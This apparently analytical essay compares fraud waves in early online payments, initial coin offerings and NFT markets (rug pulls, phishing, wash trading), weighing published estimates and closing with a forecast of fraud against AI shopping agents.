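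Around 2007, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland began to give British online banking customers card readers, small devices that use a bank card to produce a one-time code. *UK card fraud on the rise* links the readers to a 67% drop in online banking fraud, but they probably didn't cause all of it, since the two banks had only begun to send them out. The drop also didn't last, as malware drove losses to a new peak in 2009. Malware on a customer's computer can wait until the customer enters a valid code and then misuse the session. Criminals later targeted text messages, which banks also use to send codes, and Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, noted an increase in fraud involving them.

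The introduction of transaction monitoring matches the fall in losses more closely. PayPal's losses fell in the year after their peak, while it was building its monitoring system. In Britain, the cards trade body credited better detection tools at banks and shops with cutting other kinds of fraud in 2009, and online banking losses fell the year after. Banks can also check whether a login comes from a computer the customer has used before, but yearly loss totals can't separate the effect of these checks from that of monitoring.

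British losses nearly halved within 2009, too fast for gradual equipment replacement to explain. A change in the banks' filters or the loss of one gang could have caused the drop. Anderson and colleagues point out that a small number of gangs are behind many incidents, which would also explain why the loss figures are so volatile.

American bank regulators issued a much-publicised update to their guidance on online banking authentication in 2011, eleven years after PayPal's peak. Many institutions were still poorly prepared to follow it the next year, according to Information Security Media Group's *Faces of Fraud* (2012). The earlier pressure on PayPal came from the card system. Besides the MasterCard fine, PayPal's payment processor and bank could demand a cash reserve if chargebacks passed 1% of card volume. The card companies could also enforce their rules by cutting PayPal off, without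 waiting for a new law.

### Where card fraud went after the chip

Chip and PIN became mandatory in British shops in 2005, replacing the magnetic stripe and signature. A thief with a stolen card now needed its four-digit code, and a copy of the stripe no longer worked at a chip terminal. But online shops can't read a chip, so a thief needs only the card's details to buy from them.

*UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge University security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, collects the industry's figures from 2004 on. Fraud with lost and stolen cards and cards intercepted in the post fell fairly steadily after the UK introduced chip and PIN. Card-not-present fraud, which covers internet, telephone and mail orders, rose to a peak of £328.4 million in 2008. Total losses on cards, cheques and online banking rose from £503 million in 2004 to £704.3 million in 2008, so chip and PIN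 did not lower the total in its first years.

Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because people were buying more online. The movement of fraud abroad is clearer evidence of displacement. Criminals copied the magnetic stripes on British cards and used the copies in countries where shops and cash machines still accepted them. *UK card fraud on the rise* reports that fraud inside Britain fell by 4% over a year, but that a rise in theft abroad more than offset the fall. The new system also made copying easier at first, because it put PIN terminals in many more places, and criminals could tamper with them to record both card data and PINs.

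Counterfeit card fraud peaked at £169.8 million in 2008 and fell to £42.1 million by 2012. The decline began in 2009, four years after chip and PIN became mandatory in the UK, and the industry attributed it to the spread of chip terminals abroad. Like the car immobilisers of the 1990s, chip and PIN had most of its effect once few unprotected targets were left.

Card-not-present fraud also fell, to £220.9 million in 2011 according to Tavan. The industry attributed this to 3-D Secure, which asks an online shopper for a password that the card's issuer checks. But the banks changed their terms at the same time. Royal Bank of Scotland, for example, told customers that they were "financially responsible for all uses" of its version. If a thief learned the password, the bank could refuse a refund, and its fraud figures would then leave out the customer's loss.

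### How far to trust the totals

This problem affects every British figure above, because the industry counted the losses of banks and merchants but not those of customers whom a bank refused to refund. Nobody has published the missing amount. Financial firms received 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012, but many of those had nothing to do with fraud. Anderson and colleagues suspect that bank losses fell after 2008 partly because banks pushed the cost onto merchants and cardholders, and they note that British customers had weaker protection than American ones.

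They also show how much a fraud rate depends on the choice of market size. Internet fraud on British cards came to £135 million in 2010, which they treat as a lower bound. That is 0.5% of £27 billion in online retail sales, or 0.27% of a broader estimate of about £50 billion of online shopping for 2009. Both rates are far below CyberSource's figures for the same years.

Their own figure for phishing income started from an estimate that up to 560,000 people a year gave away their login details. The original calculation multiplied this by an average loss of $572 per victim to get $320 million. By 2012 they considered the $572 "extremely suspect". They refused to add their categories into one total, because the roughest estimates would have outweighed the best ones.

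Most of the team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Payment fraud had more than doubled in value over seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of payments. Clayton, one of the researchers, reports that card-not-present fraud in Britain had doubled in both number and value, while the volume of payments had more than doubled. He also admits that researchers get much of the industry data under confidentiality agreements, so others cannot reproduce the results.

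The follow-up study used official figures of £51.1 million for online banking fraud in 2011 and £121.4 million in 2017, according to Computing's *Online banking fraud has doubled since 2011, claim Cambridge University security researchers* (2019). The industry had originally announced £35.4 million for 2011, so comparing that figure with the 2017 one overstates the growth. In 2012 the researchers believed that their estimates were of the right order of magnitude and often within a factor of two. Their estimate for British online banking fraud was about £24 million, a little less than half the later official figure.

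## Initial coin offerings, 2016 to 2018

Estimates of the share of initial coin offerings (ICOs) that were fraudulent range from 2% to nearly 80%, mainly because the people who made them counted different things. Estimates of online banking fraud vary much less.

### From white paper to exchange

An issuer first wrote a white paper describing the planned product, the team and the terms of the sale. *Initial Coin Offerings, Information Disclosure, and Fraud* (Hornuf, Kück and Schwienbacher, 2019) compares the white paper to the prospectus for a share sale, but a white paper had no standard format and no financial authority approved it. The issuer then advertised the offering on listing websites such as ICOBench. Listing was usually free and took little more than filling in a form, according to *Don't trust, verify* (Phua, Sang and colleagues).

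During the sale, buyers sent cryptocurrency to an address the issuer published and received tokens in return. Nearly nine in ten of the offerings that Hornuf and colleagues studied used Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs called smart contracts. Many issuers set a hard cap, the most they would accept, and fewer set a soft cap, a minimum the sale had to reach or buyers got their money back.

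A token might eventually pay for the issuer's service or entitle its holder to a share of the profits, but some buyers only planned to sell it as soon as a cryptocurrency exchange listed it. Phua and colleagues cite an average first-day return of 384%, which excludes tokens that never reached an exchange.

Nobody audited how issuers spent the money. White papers often left out legal information, and Finance Magnates' *Study Reveals Critical Information is Missing from ICO Whitepapers* describes a study suggesting that issuers frequently structured their offerings to avoid existing rules. Cheated buyers couldn't ask a card company for a chargeback. In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. The Ethereum community changed the blockchain to return the money, but ordinary victims couldn't expect that.

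Fraud in a coin offering could come from the organisers or from outsiders. The organisers of Benebit vanished with $2.7 million after spending about $500,000 on marketing and using photographs of staff at a British school to represent their team. In July 2017 an attacker replaced the payment address on the website of CoinDash, an Israeli company, and buyers sent the attacker 43,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) within seven minutes. CoinDash later announced that the attacker had returned 30,000.

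### How many offerings were frauds

The most quoted estimate of the share of ICOs that were scams comes from Satis Group, an ICO advisory firm. People usually round it to 80%, but CoinDesk's *More Than Three-Quarters of ICOs Were Scams* gives 78%. The Wall Street Journal searched offerings for warning signs twice in 2018. Knowledge at Wharton reports the first count, in May, and The Block's *WSJ* reports the second, which was larger. Fintech News Singapore describes a study by two researchers, Liebau and Schueffel, whose estimate is at the low end.

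| Estimate | Offerings | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satis Group | Launched by mid-2018 | No intention of doing the project, or called a scam online | 78% by number, 11% by value |
| Wall Street Journal, May 2018 | 1,450 | Red flags in the offering | 271 (19%) |
| Wall Street Journal, December 2018 | 3,300 | Copied text, false identities, improbable returns | 513 (16%) |
| Hornuf and colleagues | 1,393, September 2016 to July 2018 | Deceit by issuers or outsiders, reported by good media or confirmed | 274 (20%) |
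| Phua and colleagues, known scams | 5,935, listed August 2018 to August 2019 | On a public list of scams and found in another source | 115 (2%) |
| Phua and colleagues, model | The same 5,935 | Known scams plus an estimate of undetected ones | 21% to 39% |
| Liebau and Schueffel | 45 from 2016 | Called a scam; ruled a scam by a court | 6.7%; 2.2% |

Satis relied partly on message boards and other websites, which is a loose test of fraud. Hornuf and colleagues point out that people often call a project a scam when it is merely bad. Counting every failed project as a scam would produce a high figure. A Boston College team cited by CoinDesk found that more than half of the projects it examined were inactive within four months of their sales. Liebau and Schueffel got 49% when they treated every project without fully transparent data as a scam, and they compared this with research suggesting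 that about 40% of new technology ventures fail.

Satis's 11% by value rests on three offerings. CoinGeek gives the breakdown: $660 million for Pincoin, $600 million for AriseBank, about $50 million for Savedroid and $30 million for all the other scams together, out of $11.9 billion invested. (CoinDesk gives $1.7 billion for the scams' share, which would be 14% of that total.)

The AriseBank figure is wrong. Prosecutors at the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that its founder had falsely claimed to have raised $600 million, and the court ordered him to repay $4,258,073, according to *Cryptocurrency CEO Sentenced to Five Years in $4 Million Crypto Scheme*. Savedroid doesn't belong on the list, because its founder only pretended to run off with the money in April 2018 as a publicity stunt, as The Next Web's *Is it gone, is it not?* (2018) reported a day later. Correcting both lowers the share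 of money that went to scams to about 6%, or about 0.3% without Pincoin, so most of the offerings that Satis called scams must have raised very little.

The Wall Street Journal looked for red flags in coin offerings' paperwork by comparing sentences across white papers, running reverse image searches on team photographs from 343 projects, and searching for phrases such as "guaranteed profit". Investors had put more than $1 billion into the flagged projects. Hornuf and colleagues object that honest issuers also copied white papers, to save on legal costs. A careful liar who wrote original text would also pass the tests. *WSJ Study Reveals Flood of Fraudulent ICOs* (Abdel-Qader, 2018) called the flagged projects "pure scams", which the tests could not establish.

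Hornuf and colleagues searched the web for each offering's name together with words such as "scam" and "ponzi". Their 20% figure is the share of offerings affected by fraud, including cases like CoinDash in which the issuer was a victim. Outsiders were behind 166 cases and issuers behind 146, with some overlap, so about 10% of offerings involved suspected or confirmed fraud by the issuer. That 10% includes a few issuers whose only offense may have been selling unregistered securities. The researchers also counted a case as confirmed fraud if the issuer stopped communicating two weeks after the sale and never resumed, although a start-up can also go quiet because it has run out of money.

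Counting only court rulings gives the lowest estimate of fraud, because courts are slow. By the time of Liebau and Schueffel's study, a court had ruled against only one of their 45 projects, Bitconnect, which had promised returns of up to 40% a month. Hornuf and colleagues found that issuers were behind fraud in 43% of the 2016 offerings they studied, 14% of those from 2017 and 8.3% of those from 2018. This contradicts critics who said that issuers in 2016, before the boom, were probably more sincere than later ones. However, the sample included few offerings from 2016, and frauds from 2018 had less time to come to light.

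Phua and colleagues tried to estimate what share of offerings were scams, including those nobody had exposed. Known scams made up 1.9% of their sample, which is the share of offerings that were scams multiplied by the share of scams that were exposed. This could mean 20% were scams and about one in ten was exposed, or 39% were scams and about one in twenty was exposed. To separate the two shares, the researchers used signs of enthusiasm, such as recent Bitcoin returns and downloads of trading apps, assuming that these affect how many scams people launch but not the share that gets exposed. Four versions of the model put the share of offerings that were scams at 20.6%, 28.7%, 38.3% and 38.7%.

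The assumption that enthusiasm doesn't affect detection is the weak point. Tokens sold at the top of a boom had further to fall, and buyers who have lost money are more likely to complain. The researchers' figure of $12 billion in possible losses is even weaker, because it assumes that 40% of offerings were scams and that scams raised as much on average as other offerings, $5.07 million. Their lowest estimate of the share of scams would give $6.2 billion if scams raised that average amount.

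About 10% is a reasonable starting point for the share of issuers who set out to cheat, and 20% to 40% allows for cases that never became public. The fraud rate by value is much less certain. Satis found that most scams took almost no money, while Hornuf and colleagues found that fraud was concentrated in the larger sales.

### What predicted fraud

Hornuf and colleagues found that almost nothing issuers disclosed helped distinguish frauds from other offerings. Issuers in the fraud group were less likely to explain how they would spend the money (28.5% against 45.4%), but the difference hardly mattered once the researchers controlled for other features. Issuers in that group were more likely to check buyers' identities (70% against 59%), but these checks give buyers no information about the issuer.

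Offerings touched by fraud raised $41.4 million on average, against $11.1 million for the rest. One sale inflates this gap. The largest in the sample, at $4.2 billion, must be in the fraud group, because the spread of the other group is far too small to include it. Without that sale, the fraud group's average is about $22 million, still double the other group's. The link between fraud and the amount raised makes sense for fraud by outsiders as well as by issuers, since a thief who fakes a payment page will choose a sale with a lot of money coming in.

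The other predictor was publishing the project's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Projects that did so had a fraud probability about seven percentage points higher, and fraud by outsiders accounted for the increase. Hornuf and colleagues think open code helped attackers find weaknesses. Some of the effect may only reflect how well known these projects were, because sending fake emails to buyers doesn't require the code.

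Phua and colleagues compared what issuers told different listing sites and found conflicting details in 34% of cases. AdHive, for example, gave its hard cap as $17.49 million on one site and $12 million on two others. The researchers argue that dishonest issuers gave conflicting details on purpose, to drive away people who check.

In their model, some of the people who see an offer are naive and will pay, and the rest are astute and never will. Astute people still cost the issuer time, because they ask awkward questions that it can't ignore without raising suspicion. Let z be the naive share, G the profit from each naive buyer and C the cost of dealing with each astute one. If N(d) and A(d) are the shares of naive and astute people who stay interested after the issuer plants d contradictions, the expected profit per person is:

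zG × N(d) − (1 − z)C × A(d)

With no contradictions, everyone stays, and the scam is profitable only if z is greater than C/(G + C), where z is the naive share of the audience, G is the gain from each naive buyer and C is the cost of each astute person. Suppose 10,000 people see the offer, ten of them are naive, each naive buyer is worth $500, and each astute person costs $1. The issuer takes in $5,000, spends $9,990 and loses $4,990. If a few contradictions put off three of the ten naive people and 95% of the astute ones, the issuer takes in $3,500, spends about $500 and makes a profit of about $3,000.

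Herley, who also studied money mules, applied the same reasoning to "Nigerian prince" emails. An absurd story saves the fraudster from long conversations with people who will never send money. Fake bank websites, by contrast, are meticulous because nobody has to talk to the visitors. A fraudster who can answer questions with cheap software has less reason to put off sceptics, so crude mistakes may become a less useful warning sign.

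An offering with at least one contradiction had more than three times the risk of a later scam allegation, and each additional contradiction raised the risk by 14%. The typical wallet holding tokens from such offerings was worth 60% less, and their Reddit forums had about 47% fewer questions. Offerings endorsed by a celebrity, as AriseBank's was, had more than 25 times the risk, though that multiple can't be very precise because there were only 115 known scams.

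Carelessness could also produce conflicting details, as when an issuer updates one site and forgets another. Phua and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation comes from news of American regulatory action. Each additional article lowered the odds that an offering in the next month had a contradiction by 20.5%, but existing issuers were no more likely to correct theirs. This suggests that the news kept some issuers out of the market instead of making everyone more careful, although those who stayed away may have included careless amateurs as well as crooks. Either way, contradictions are a useful warning but far from proof of fraud. Only 4% of the offerings with a contradiction drew a scam allegation, compared with 1% of the others.

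### What ended the wave

The first major official response came in July 2017, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, published a report on The DAO. The SEC concluded that the fund's tokens were securities, so existing law covered them. It applied the Howey test, under which an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. China banned ICOs in September, and FinTelegram reports that South Korea was considering a ban too.

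The table compares these and later actions with the money raised. The figures come from three trackers that don't agree, so only comparisons within one tracker are safe. Coinschedule counted about $13 billion between April 2014 and May 2018, according to London Business School, while Elementus (2018), which read the totals from the Ethereum blockchain, counted $28.4 billion by the end of August 2018.

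| Date | Official action | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | SEC report on The DAO | – |
| September 2017 | China bans ICOs | – |
| December 2017 | – | $1.44 billion, a record (CoinDesk) |
| January 2018 | Texas and North Carolina act against Bitconnect; SEC halts AriseBank | $6.3 billion for January to March (CoinDesk) |
| March 2018 | – | $5.8 billion (Coinschedule) |
| August 2018 | – | Nearly $1.5 billion (Elementus) |
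| December 2018 | Court orders AriseBank executives to pay nearly $2.7 million | – |
| January 2019 | – | About $0.3 billion (Coinschedule) |
| June 2019 | SEC sues Kik, a messaging company, over its 2017 sale | – |

The early rules didn't stop the boom. Issuers raised more in the first three months of 2018 than in all of 2017, according to CoinDesk's data (McIntosh, 2018, *At $6.3 Billion, ICO Funding in Q1 2018 Has Already Surpassed All*). Elementus puts the peak in February. Coinschedule's total for January 2019 was about 95% below its total for March 2018, according to CoinGeek.

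Falling prices fit this timing better. Bitcoin reached almost $20,000 in December 2017 and lost more than 80% of its value within a year. Masiak, Block and colleagues (2019), in *Initial coin offerings (ICOs)*, analysed 104 weeks of data from 2017 and 2018 with a model that predicts each series from its own past and the past of the others. Unexpected rises in cryptocurrency prices substantially increased ICO funding, and changes in ICO growth tended to persist, which may be why funding peaked a couple of months after Bitcoin's price. Price volatility had no significant effect.

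The market began to weaken before prices fell. EY's *Initial coin offerings (ICOs)* (2018) reports that more than 90% of projects reached their funding goals in June 2017 but fewer than 25% did in November, while Bitcoin was still climbing. There may have been too many offerings for the available buyers, or China's ban on ICOs may have removed some buyers. *Initial Coin Offerings*, a study of token sales and their later performance, found the market highly sensitive to such events, including Facebook's ban on ICO advertising.

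*Ban, Boom, and Echo! Entrepreneurship and Initial Coin Offerings* (Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, 2022) covers 108 countries and reports that a ban in one country was followed by more low-rated offerings elsewhere in the short term. In the long term, the number of offerings fell, especially low-rated ones. Regulation therefore probably reduced the share of low-rated offerings and may have hastened the decline, but the price collapse better explains why funding fell so quickly.

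Enforcement against individual issuers came too late to have much effect. By December 2022, according to Phua and colleagues, the SEC had acted against 64 ICOs and other cryptocurrency offerings, and the judgments totalled $354.5 million, about 3% of the $12 billion they think buyers may have lost. Enforcement figures also don't measure deceit. The SEC sued Kik, which had raised about $100 million from more than 10,000 people, for selling unregistered securities, a charge that doesn't require proof that anyone lied.

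ICO fraud shrank largely because people stopped buying, and nobody knows how the fraud rate would have changed if they had continued. In online payments, by contrast, PayPal's loss rate fell while its payments kept growing, so its controls were holding down fraud in an active market.

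## NFT markets, 2021 to 2022

The market for NFTs (non-fungible tokens) is easier to study than coin offerings were, because the blockchain publicly records nearly every sale, with the price and the addresses of both parties. Researchers still disagree widely about how much of the trading was fake.

An NFT is a unique token that records who owns a particular item, usually a digital picture stored elsewhere. Creators typically sell NFTs in collections of several thousand, and owners resell them on marketplaces such as OpenSea. *NFT Wash Trading* (von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that trading grew from $12 million in September 2020 to more than $3.5 billion in September 2021.

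Three abuses were common. Creators took buyers' money and abandoned their projects, thieves stole tokens through phishing, and wash traders bought from themselves.

### Abandoned projects and stolen tokens

*A Deep Dive into NFT Rug Pulls* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes AniMoon, which was supposed to be a video game based on Pokémon. The team attracted more than 90,000 people to a chat server and promised buyers physical prizes and cash dividends. On January 7, 2022, the team put its sale contract on the Ethereum blockchain. By January 18 buyers had paid 1,669 ether, worth about $6.3 million, for 9,999 NFTs, and the team had earned roughly $470,000 more from its cut of resales. That day it withdrew all the ether from the contract and sent it to two cryptocurrency exchanges. The project's website and chat server later went dead.

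Traders call it a rug pull when the creators of an NFT project abandon it and keep the buyers' money. In the cases that *Understanding Rug Pulls* (2023) covers, 8% of creators cashed out within a day of launching and 44% within a week.

Huang and colleagues searched 173,373 NFT projects for the same pattern. Their program flagged a project only if its creators had made money, its price had fallen by more than 99% and not recovered, transfers had dropped by more than 99% since the first month, and a linked website or social media account had shut down or gone quiet. It flagged 7,487 projects, or 4.3%. It could not flag projects without such links, and only 22,506 had any. Among those, it flagged 33%.

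The program caught 232 of 253 known rug pulls and flagged none of the 1,000 most popular projects, though popular projects are an easy test. A sincere artist who stopped posting after their collection failed would meet all four conditions, so the count, as with coin offerings, includes failures as well as frauds.

Some contracts contain better evidence of deceit. Cat&Mouse declared a supply of 8,390 NFTs, but its code let the administrators create up to 50,000, and 8,879 were in circulation. Huang and colleagues found 628 projects that had secretly issued more tokens than they declared.

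Phishing works differently for NFTs than for bank accounts. Ethereum lets owners authorise someone else to move their tokens, which marketplaces need to complete sales. A thief sets up a fake marketplace or giveaway page that asks for this permission, and an owner who approves the request can lose a whole collection. According to The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, the US Treasury counted $100 million of NFTs stolen through scams between July 2021 and July 2022, including $24 million in May 2022. That is about 0.4% of the $25 billion in NFT sales for 2021, although the periods don't match and some of those sales were fake.

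### Finding fake trades on a public ledger

Because one person can own any number of wallets, a wash trade looks at first like a sale between strangers. Analysts look for signs that the same person is on both sides:

- The buyer and the seller have the same address.
- The NFT travels in a closed loop, as when wallet A sells it to wallet B and B sells it back.
- The same wallet buys the same NFT three or more times, which catches longer loops.
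- One wallet funded both the buyer and the seller. Every wallet needs ether to pay transaction costs, and someone who runs ten wallets will often fill them all from one.

Von Wachter and colleagues represented each NFT's history as a network, with addresses as points and transactions as arrows, and searched it for closed loops. They also flagged chains of sales that took less than 12 hours with a price change of no more than 5%. Their data cover the 52 largest collections up to November 2021. Nearly half the loops closed within a day. In total they flagged 2.04% of sales, worth $149.5 million, which they call a lower bound because careful traders can avoid both patterns.

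*NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum* (Alsie L., 2022) describes how an analyst known as hildobby applied all four tests to the whole Ethereum NFT market. Using the data platform Dune, hildobby found that wash trades made up 1.5% of all trades but almost 45% of trading value, or more than $30 billion. *Can AI Detect Wash Trading?* (Hemenway Falk, Tsoukalas and Zhang, 2023) used similar tests on three marketplaces. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a program that looks for loops and repeated trades.

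| Source | Market | Fake share by number | Fake share by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Wachter and colleagues | 52 collections to November 2021 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Alsie L. | All Ethereum marketplaces | 1.5% | almost 45% |
| Alsie L. | OpenSea | under 1% | 2.4% |
| Alsie L. | LooksRare | 25% | 98% |
| Hemenway Falk and colleagues | OpenSea | 31% | 26% |
| Hemenway Falk and colleagues | Blur | 41% | 58% |
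| Hemenway Falk and colleagues | LooksRare | 41% | 96% |
| Niu and colleagues | LooksRare | 22% | 95% |

Everyone agrees that nearly all the value traded on LooksRare was fake. For OpenSea, the estimates differ tenfold, probably because of the funding test. Hildobby's version compares only the wallets that *first* funded the buyer and the seller. Hemenway Falk and colleagues flag a trade if any one wallet ever sent ether to both, apart from smart contracts and known exchanges. A mutual friend or an unlabelled payment service could trigger that. On OpenSea their funding test alone flagged 22% of value, while their back-and-forth test flagged 0.7%. The lower estimate is more believable. (*NFT Bubbles* (2023) also puts OpenSea at about 2%, but it uses hildobby's method, so it is not a second opinion.)

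Blur is harder to judge. Dune's *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum part 2* argues that its volume was legitimate, while Hemenway Falk and colleagues found that 58% was wash trading. Their back-and-forth test applies to a whole collection, so it also flags two active traders who sell each other different NFTs from the same collection. But the test flagged only 27% of Blur's value, so such trades can't explain the whole gap between the two findings.

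Hemenway Falk and colleagues report averages of 38% of trades and 60% of value, but these give equal weight to three marketplaces of very different sizes. Weighted by size, the averages are about 33% of trades and 68% of value.

Researchers used public NFT trading records to check the rounding test that Cong and colleagues had applied to cryptocurrency exchanges. The test estimated that 13% of trading value was fake on Blur, 76% on LooksRare and 52% on OpenSea. If the wallet tests are right, those estimates were off by 19 to 46 percentage points. Benford's law was little use because genuine NFT trades don't follow it either. Analysts can run the wallet tests on stablecoin payments between AI agents, which leave a similar public record.

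### A few trades, most of the money

According to Dune's figures, the average wash trade was about fifty times as large as the average genuine one. This was because marketplaces such as LooksRare and X2Y2 gave traders tokens in proportion to the value they traded, so one sale at $10 million earned as much as a thousand sales at $10,000 and cost far less in blockchain transaction fees. Reuters' *Unreal demand?* reports that two wallets on LooksRare made the 27 most expensive NFT sales of January 2022, which totaled $1.3 billion.

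Wash trading looked different before these rewards. Von Wachter and colleagues, whose data end before LooksRare opened, found that wash trades made up almost the same share of trades by number as by value. By Dune's figures, wash trades peaked at over 25% of all trades in late 2018 but rarely exceeded 10% of trading value before 2022. Someone who wants a collection to look popular needs many sales, but the sale prices can be low.

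### When a fake trade pays

LooksRare opened in January 2022 and charged a 2% fee on each sale. At the end of each day, it divided a fixed number of its own LOOKS tokens among that day's traders. yyctrader reports in *LooksRare Surges to $7B Valuation as Torrid Volumes Fuel Staking Rewards* that for the first 30 days, traders shared 2.87 million tokens a day, worth about $14.3 million at $5 each.

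Both the buyer and the seller earned tokens, and a wash trader is both. Let R be the day's rewards in dollars, V the value of all trades that day, v the value of the fake trade, f the fee rate and g the transaction cost. The profit is:

R × v/V − f × v − g

Suppose a trader sells an NFT to another of their own wallets for $1 million on a day when total trading is $500 million, and pays $200 in transaction costs. The reward is about $28,700 and the fee is $20,000, so the trader makes about $8,500. If total trading is $800 million, the reward is only $17,900 and the trader loses about $2,300. Ignoring transaction costs, fake trades are profitable as long as total daily trading stays below R/f, the daily reward pool divided by the fee rate, which is about $717 million here.

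Creators' royalties would be another cost, but yyctrader found that the most traded collections on LooksRare charged none. LooksRare's fees went to people who had locked up LOOKS tokens with the marketplace, so a wash trader who held 10% of the locked tokens got a tenth of the fee back. That refund raises the break-even point to about $796 million.

Traders learned the day's total only at the close, so they had to guess it, and the tokens could lose value before they sold them. A LooksRare spokesperson pointed to these risks when Reuters asked about suspicious sales. In one case, a picture of a pixelated character sold for about $50.6 million on January 12, and the buyer sold it back five minutes later for about $49.6 million. The difference is almost exactly the 2% fee, as if the first wallet had bought the picture back with the money it had just received.

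Traders have a reason to add fake trades as long as they are profitable, which pushes total volume toward the break-even point. Reported volume then reflects the marketplace's reward budget more than demand. NFTgators' *LooksRare Volume Continues to Fall as Tiered Rewards System Loses Its Sparkle* reports an average of about $550 million a day for the first 30 days, which is in the expected range. The same thing happened earlier at Rarible, another marketplace. Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, reports that Rarible's rewards exceeded its fees and that it reached 41% of all NFT trading in December 2020, most of it wash trading.

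### Who made money

Fake trades can also be profitable if they persuade a real buyer to overpay. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis and so benefits from worry about crypto crime, looked for such trades in 2021 data. It counted a sale as suspect if the seller, or whoever first funded the seller, had also funded the buyer. Blockworks' *Wash Trading, Which Inflates NFT Prices, Growing ‘Area of Concern’ for Traders* reports that 262 people had made more than 25 such sales. Of these, 110 made a combined profit of nearly $8.9 million, and the other 152 together lost about $417,000.

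58% of habitual wash traders lost money, but the average loser lost about $2,700 while the average winner made about $81,000. The sample excludes people who gave up wash trading after a few tries, as well as sales in currencies other than ether. Despite Chainalysis's commercial interest, its head of research told CoinDesk (2022) that it was "not a very good idea to get into crime in NFTs because it's expensive".

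Later evidence also indicates that the typical wash trader gained little. Hemenway Falk and colleagues found that the median profit of groups of linked wash-trading wallets was close to zero on all three marketplaces. This may understate gains on LooksRare, since they compared what wallets paid and received for NFTs and don't mention the reward tokens. Von Wachter and colleagues found that NFTs sold for 31% more on average in the next sale after a wash trade, but in most collections they could not show statistically that the wash trade caused the rise.

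### Which law applied

The United States has banned wash trading in commodity markets since 1936, but it was unclear whether the ban covered NFTs. Two crypto lawyers told Reuters in February 2022 that the LooksRare trades were not illegal, because no equivalent rules governed NFTs. Another lawyer, David Silver, told Fortune (2022) that wash trading was market manipulation whether it involved "stocks, bonds, Bitcoin, NFTs, or baseball cards". Reuters quoted a lawyer at Reed Smith as saying that most countries don't treat an NFT as a financial product if it represents a genuinely unique item.

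American prosecutors could avoid that question by charging ordinary fraud. In an early case, they charged the two founders of Frosties, who had abandoned the project after it took more than $1.3 million from buyers. The offences carried up to 20 years in prison.

The best-known case went badly for prosecutors. In June 2022 they charged Nathaniel Chastain, a former OpenSea manager, with wire fraud for buying NFTs he knew the site was about to feature on its homepage. The press called it insider trading, but the charge didn't depend on whether NFTs were securities. A jury convicted him in May 2023, and he served three months in prison while his appeal was pending, according to SKrypto's *A Lack of Integrity Is Not a Crime*.

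In July 2025, an appeals court threw out Chastain's conviction. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Vacates NFT “Insider Trading” Conviction in United States v. Chastain* (2025) explains that the trial judge had let the jury convict him of misusing confidential information even if it had no commercial value to OpenSea. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, and worthless information isn't property. Prosecutors decided against a retrial. Roy's *US drops case against ex-OpenSea executive in NFT insider trading probe* (2026) reports that under an agreement filed in January 2026, Chastain gave up about $47,000 in ether and could ask for his $50,000 fine back. Prosecutors dropped the charges on February 18, 2026, according to Inner City Press (2026).

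### What ended the wave

The prosecutions could not have caused the fall in fake trading on LooksRare, because it happened before prosecutors charged Chastain, and his case didn't cover fake trading. LooksRare cut its daily rewards by about half on February 10, 2022, and NFTgators reports that trading immediately dropped sharply. By early April, the token's price had also crashed to just above its starting price. Lower rewards and a lower token price both reduce R, and so reduce the amount of fake trading that can be profitable.

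The *share* of trading that was fake fell much later. Niu and colleagues found that it stayed above 92% through April, even after the first cut, and declined only after LooksRare reduced rewards again in May. The formula predicts this pattern. At a constant token price, the second cut lowers the break-even point from $340 million a day to $134 million, and the last one lowers it to $72 million. Fake trades make up most of the volume until the break-even point gets close to the amount of genuine trading. In January 2023 the fake share was still 69.5%.

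Other abuses peaked later than wash trading. Huang and colleagues found that activity in projects whose creators later abandoned them kept rising until August 2022, and phishing thefts were unusually high that May. By then the boom was over. Ether had lost more than three-quarters of its value between November 2021 and June 2022, and new buyers were harder to find. The Treasury did not publish its first risk assessment of NFTs until May 2024.

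## Turning the past cases into a forecast for AI agents

### Three waves side by side

Early online payments, ICOs and NFTs differ most in what brought the fraud down. The table counts time for ICOs and NFTs from the start of their booms, because both existed earlier on a small scale. For British online banking, it counts from 2004, when the loss figures begin.

| | Online banking and card payments | ICOs | NFTs |
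|---|---|---|---|
| Start to peak | Under a year at PayPal; about five years in British online banking | About two years | 16 months for fake trades; about two years for abandoned projects |
| Fraud rate at peak | 1.21% by value at PayPal; 3.6% of revenue at online shops | About 10% of offerings; 0.3% to 14% of money raised, depending on how one corrects a single data set | Thefts about 0.4% by value; 4.3% of projects abandoned; fake trades almost 45% by value |
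| Main abuse | Stolen cards and passwords | Issuers who took the money; fake payment addresses | Fake trades; abandoned projects |
| First effective control | PayPal's bank-account test and $250 limit, 2000 | None clear | LooksRare's cuts to trading rewards, 2022 |
| First rule | Refund rules already existed; updated guidance on logins, 2011 | SEC report and Chinese ban, 2017 | None for NFTs; charges under ordinary fraud law, 2022 |
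| Cause of decline | Mostly company controls | Falling cryptocurrency prices | Lower rewards and falling prices |

The ICO column is the weakest because its peak is the peak in money raised. Nobody knows which month had the highest fraud rate.

Agent shopping has no single launch date. If the count starts in November 2026, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, fraud would peak between autumn 2027 and late 2028 if it follows the faster cases, and around 2031 if it follows British online banking. Starting from the 2025 shopping season, when agents were already placing a few orders, would move all these dates a year earlier.

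Fraud against shopping agents will probably fall only if somebody builds controls that work, as PayPal did. The ICO and NFT waves ended because prices crashed and buyers left, but people who send an agent to buy running shoes aren't hoping to resell them at a profit, so there is no speculative bubble to burst. The token markets are a better guide to places where agents trade with each other, especially if an operator pays them to trade.

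### Six predictions

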